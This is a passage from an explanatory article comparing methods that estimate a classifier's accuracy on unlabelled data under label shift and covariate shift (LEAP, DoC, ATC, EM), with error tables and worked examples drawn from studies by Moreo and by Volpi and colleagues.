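As target samples grew from 10 to 10,000 cases, O-LEAP kept improving, while DoC often stopped improving early, in one case at about 100 cases. With several classes, DoC can't identify the class proportions from average confidence, however large the sample. But even with large samples, DoC was more accurate than O-LEAP on a dataset of poker hands.

When the target measure was F1 instead of accuracy, DoC did much worse on two-class data, and most versions of LEAP beat it on most datasets. LEAP is slower than ATC and DoC, which take under a millisecond, but an efficient implementation took at most about 0.1 seconds.

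### Three problems that reduce to one another

Moreo compared a wider range of methods, including some designed for other tasks. He first proved that, with two classes, a perfect method for any one of three problems would also solve the other two. The problems are calibrating a classifier on the target, estimating the target's class proportions, and estimating the classifier's accuracy there. A perfect method gives the right answer on any set of unlabelled cases, including subsets the user picks.

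Target 1 illustrates the proofs. In that target, the classifier labels 57% of cases B, and 98.2% of those are truly B. It labels the other 43% A, and 44.2% of those are truly A.

- **From calibration to proportions.** Average the calibrated probabilities of B over all cases. Each probability equals the share of B among the cases that receive it, so the average is the overall share of B.
- **From calibration to accuracy.** Split the cases by predicted label, calibrate each part separately, and average the probability that the label is correct. This gives 0.57 × 0.982 + 0.43 × 0.442 = 0.750.
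- **From proportions to calibration.** Group the cases that have the same score and estimate the share of B in each group. That share is the calibrated probability for the score.
- **From proportions to accuracy.** Estimate the share of B among the cases labelled B and among those labelled A. These are 0.982 and 0.558, which again give an accuracy of 0.750.
- **From accuracy to proportions.** Estimate the accuracy separately for each predicted label. The share of B is then 0.57 × 0.982 + 0.43 × (1 − 0.442) = 0.800.
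- **From accuracy to calibration.** Convert accuracy to proportions, then proportions to calibrated probabilities.

The split in the second step is necessary because probabilities that are right on average over the whole target dataset can still give the wrong accuracy estimate.

Moreo turns these proofs into practical methods by replacing the perfect solution with a real one. To predict accuracy with EM, for instance, he splits the labelled source cases and the target cases by predicted label, runs EM on each part, and combines the results. The proofs don't guarantee that this will work, since a method can be accurate on a whole dataset but inaccurate on its parts.

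### Results under label shift

The label-shift tests used ten two-class tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier. For each combination, Moreo drew 100 target samples of 250 cases each, with B's share ranging from 0% to 100%. He tested an earlier version of LEAP that used KDEy's proportions but not all the equations, so O-LEAP might have done better.

Averaging his results over the ten datasets gives these absolute errors, in percentage points. The last two columns show quantifiers that he converted into accuracy predictors by splitting the data.

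| Classifier | Source accuracy | ATC | DoC | LEAP | BBSE, soft matrix | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 10.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.6 | 12.9 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Small neural network | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 11.9 |

Moreo also ranked eleven methods on every sample, and LEAP and DoC were close, with average ranks of 4.05 and 4.17, compared with 5.65 for ATC. LEAP's lead was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods on the same samples. But the test treated the 4,000 samples as independent when they came from only ten datasets, each split once, so a lead this small might not hold on ten other datasets.

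One dataset, about yeast proteins, also strongly affects the naive Bayes row. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, which often makes its outputs far too confident. On the yeast dataset, LEAP was off by 32.5 points and DoC by 22.6. Class proportions estimated by counting predicted labels were off by 51 points on average, about the error expected if the classifier gave every case the same label. No correction based on the labels can work in that situation. Without this dataset, LEAP's average error for naive Bayes falls to 3.6 points and DoC's to 5.4.

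None of the converted methods matched the three designed for accuracy prediction. A converted method as good as those three would beat at least one of them in 75% of samples by chance. The best converted method, a calibrator designed for covariate shift, did so in 63% of samples, and EM did so in 40%.

### Why the EM-based predictor failed

The EM-based predictor was the only method significantly worse than reporting the source accuracy, even though EM was among the best methods in the same study for estimating class proportions and for calibration under label shift. Moreo's only comment on this experiment is that the converted methods are erratic, but he stresses elsewhere that EM is very sensitive to the quality of the classifier's outputs. The results for each classifier are consistent with this sensitivity. EM beat the source accuracy by more than four points with logistic regression,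 whose outputs are usually reasonably calibrated, but was more than 13 points worse with naive Bayes.

Splitting the data probably made the problem worse. On the whole of target 1, EM can use the rise in the share of cases labelled B, from 37.5% on the source to 57%. Once the cases are split by label, EM can rely only on differences between outputs within each part.

The example's classifier has no such differences. Every case labelled B has an output of 0.933, which matches the share of B among those cases on the source, so EM estimates no shift and leaves the output unchanged. The same happens for the cases labelled A. The combined accuracy estimate is therefore 0.859, the same as average confidence and further from the true 0.750 than the source accuracy of 0.825. Running EM on the whole target and then reweighting the recalls would have given exactly 0.750.

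Overconfidence has a larger effect. With doubled raw scores, every case labelled B has an output of 0.995, but the true share of B among these cases on the source is still 0.933. If EM takes its source proportions from label counts, it attributes this difference to an increase in B. Each round raises the estimated share of B among these cases, which converges to 100%. For the cases labelled A, the estimated share of B falls to zero in the same way. EM would then estimate accuracy at 100% on every target.

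A real classifier's outputs vary more, so its estimates need not be extreme. Moreo did not test EM's proportions in recall reweighting or LEAP, so the result should not count against using them there. He also did not include EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling in his label-shift accuracy tests, and that scaling might have prevented some of the failures.

### Why difference of confidences does so well

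Both studies used the regression version of DoC, not the plain subtraction. For the label-shift tests, Moreo fitted the regression to 100 samples that he made by resampling the labelled source data to random class mixes. He created the targets by the same procedure, so DoC was fitted to the same kind of shift it was tested on.

This explains how a confidence-based method can rival one built on the label-shift equations. Moreo acknowledges that some readers may consider the practice samples an unfair advantage, but he thinks DoC's results across several tasks and shifts show that the approach deserves more attention.

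The comparison seems fair when the user has good reason to expect label shift, since LEAP is built on the same assumption. But DoC fails in the same way when the assumption is wrong. In the example, a DoC regression fitted to resampled source data estimates an accuracy of 0.863 on target 3, where the true accuracy is 0.725. BBSE with recall reweighting gives the same estimate. In the resampled data, lower average confidence goes with fewer B cases, and the regression applies that relationship to target 3.

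The two studies disagree somewhat about DoC under large shifts. Moreo found that DoC's error grew with the size of the shift, while LEAP stayed very stable. Volpi and colleagues found both methods fairly stable on two-class data.

### Language models under covariate shift

Moreo used deep networks only for covariate shift. He trained the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to label reviews as positive or negative. These models are older and much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. The reviews came from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each collection. He trained a model on one collection and tested it on samples with a growing share of reviews from another.

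The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points over the six pairs of collections.

| Model | Source accuracy | ATC | DoC | LEAP | Averaged outputs | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 57.2 |
| DistilBERT | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| RoBERTa | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 21.8 |

LEAP's estimates were not significantly better than using the source accuracy as the estimate. LEAP assumes that class recalls stay the same, but in these tests the recalls could change while the class proportions stayed roughly even. Replacing KDEy inside LEAP with a quantifier better suited to covariate shift made its accuracy estimates worse.

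DoC, ATC and the method based on averaged outputs did best, with no significant differences between them. The last method averages the model's outputs over the cases that receive each label, which with two classes amounts to average confidence. Its good results are consistent with the theory that average confidence is correct under covariate shift if the outputs are completely calibrated. For BERT, however, the same method did worse than using the source accuracy as the estimate, which shows how much calibration matters.

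For the covariate shift experiments, Moreo fitted DoC's regression to ordinary random samples of the source data, because imitating the shift would have required labelled reviews from the new collection. DoC's strong results there therefore can't come from having been fitted to similar shifts.

EM performed badly, especially with BERT. Bias-corrected temperature scaling reduced EM's average error for BERT from 57.2 points to 8.2, which is still worse than using the source accuracy as the estimate. Poor calibration therefore accounts for most of EM's error with BERT, though EM's label-shift assumption is also wrong for these data.

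No method fully compensated for the largest covariate shifts. In the tests of class proportions, the methods that did best under one type of shift were often among the worst under the other. Moreo concludes that users need to be fairly sure which type they face before choosing a method, and calls for more research on telling the two types apart.

### Choosing a classifier by its estimated accuracy

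An inexact accuracy estimate can still be useful if it leads to better decisions. Developers usually train many versions of a classifier with different settings and keep the one that is most accurate on labelled source data, but that may be the wrong choice under label shift. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) used O-LEAP to choose between classifiers in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*.

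Suppose the example's classifier has a competitor that correctly labels 75% of A and 87% of B. On the source, the competitor is 81% accurate and the original is 82.5% accurate, so the usual procedure keeps the original. On target 1, however, the competitor would be 84.6% accurate and the original only 75%.

For a two-class problem, Volpi and colleagues trained about 110 versions of logistic regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and small neural networks, using various settings. Some settings gave extra weight to one class during training, which is useful if that class later becomes common. They stored all the versions and, for each new batch of unlabelled cases, used the one with the highest estimated accuracy. The tests used 1,000 batches of 100 cases from each tabular dataset, again with every mix of classes equally likely.

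Choosing by estimated accuracy gave an average true accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 74.5% for choosing on labelled source data. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses, in percent.

| Dataset | Chosen on source data | Chosen by O-LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| german | 49.6 | 76.9 |
| abalone | 9.0 | 23.3 |
| yeast | 64.1 | 75.6 |
| academic-success | 66.9 | 73.6 |
| obesity | 93.1 | 92.4 |
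| phishing | 80.6 | 74.3 |
| wine-quality | 42.3 | 34.9 |

The first three datasets account for roughly 70% of the average gain. On german, the accuracy of the classifier chosen on source data averaged about 50% and varied between batches as the share of one class would, so it appears to have given every case the same label. O-LEAP's advantage there came largely from avoiding this very poor classifier. On many other datasets, the two procedures differed by less than a point.

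The benefit grew with the size of the shift. When the proportions had changed little, the usual procedure was close to an ideal one that always picks the best classifier for the batch. With large shifts, the usual procedure fell well behind the ideal, while O-LEAP stayed fairly close to it.

These results are good evidence that O-LEAP's estimates can guide decisions on tabular data when label shift holds. But choosing a classifier only requires ranking the candidates. If the estimates were 10 points too high for every candidate, they would still identify the best one, but they would be a poor guide to whether that classifier is safe to use.

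The estimate for the chosen classifier also tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to have an upward error. Suppose ten classifiers are all 80% accurate and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2.35 points, as in the earlier calculation for target 1. The highest estimate would average about 83.6%. The effect is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they usually are for similar classifiers. A user who also needs an accuracy figure could split both the unlabelled cases and the labelled validation data in half, choose the classifier with one half and estimate its accuracy with the other.

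### The missing comparison on deep networks

No published study seems to have tested COTT and the estimators that correct for new class proportions on the same shifts. Neither Volpi and colleagues nor Moreo included COTT in their comparisons. The main tests of COTT, in 2023, came before LEAP and mostly used image data whose class proportions stayed the same. The closest substitute is Q-COT, but it lacks COTT's threshold and was tested only on tabular data.

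Results from the two groups of studies can't be compared directly. COTT's average error of 1.7 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 is lower than LEAP's on most of the tabular datasets, but the studies used different classifiers, sample sizes and shifts.

The strongest evidence for LEAP likewise does not extend to deep networks. The neural networks in the tabular tests had at most a few layers, and Volpi and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. Deep networks could make the task easier, since a more accurate classifier separates the classes better and so allows more precise estimates of their proportions. The task could also be harder, because deep networks' raw outputs are often overconfident and some image datasets have hundreds of classes, which would require LEAP to estimate tens of thousands of cells.

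For large language models used as classifiers, the evidence is even less direct. The BERT-type models in Moreo's study had a classification layer trained on thousands of labelled reviews, and he tested them only under covariate shift. A model that classifies text by following written instructions may give only a label, without a softmax output over the classes. Recall reweighting with hard BBSE would still be possible, given labelled examples for measuring the recalls, but ATC, DoC and COT would first need some other measure of confidence.
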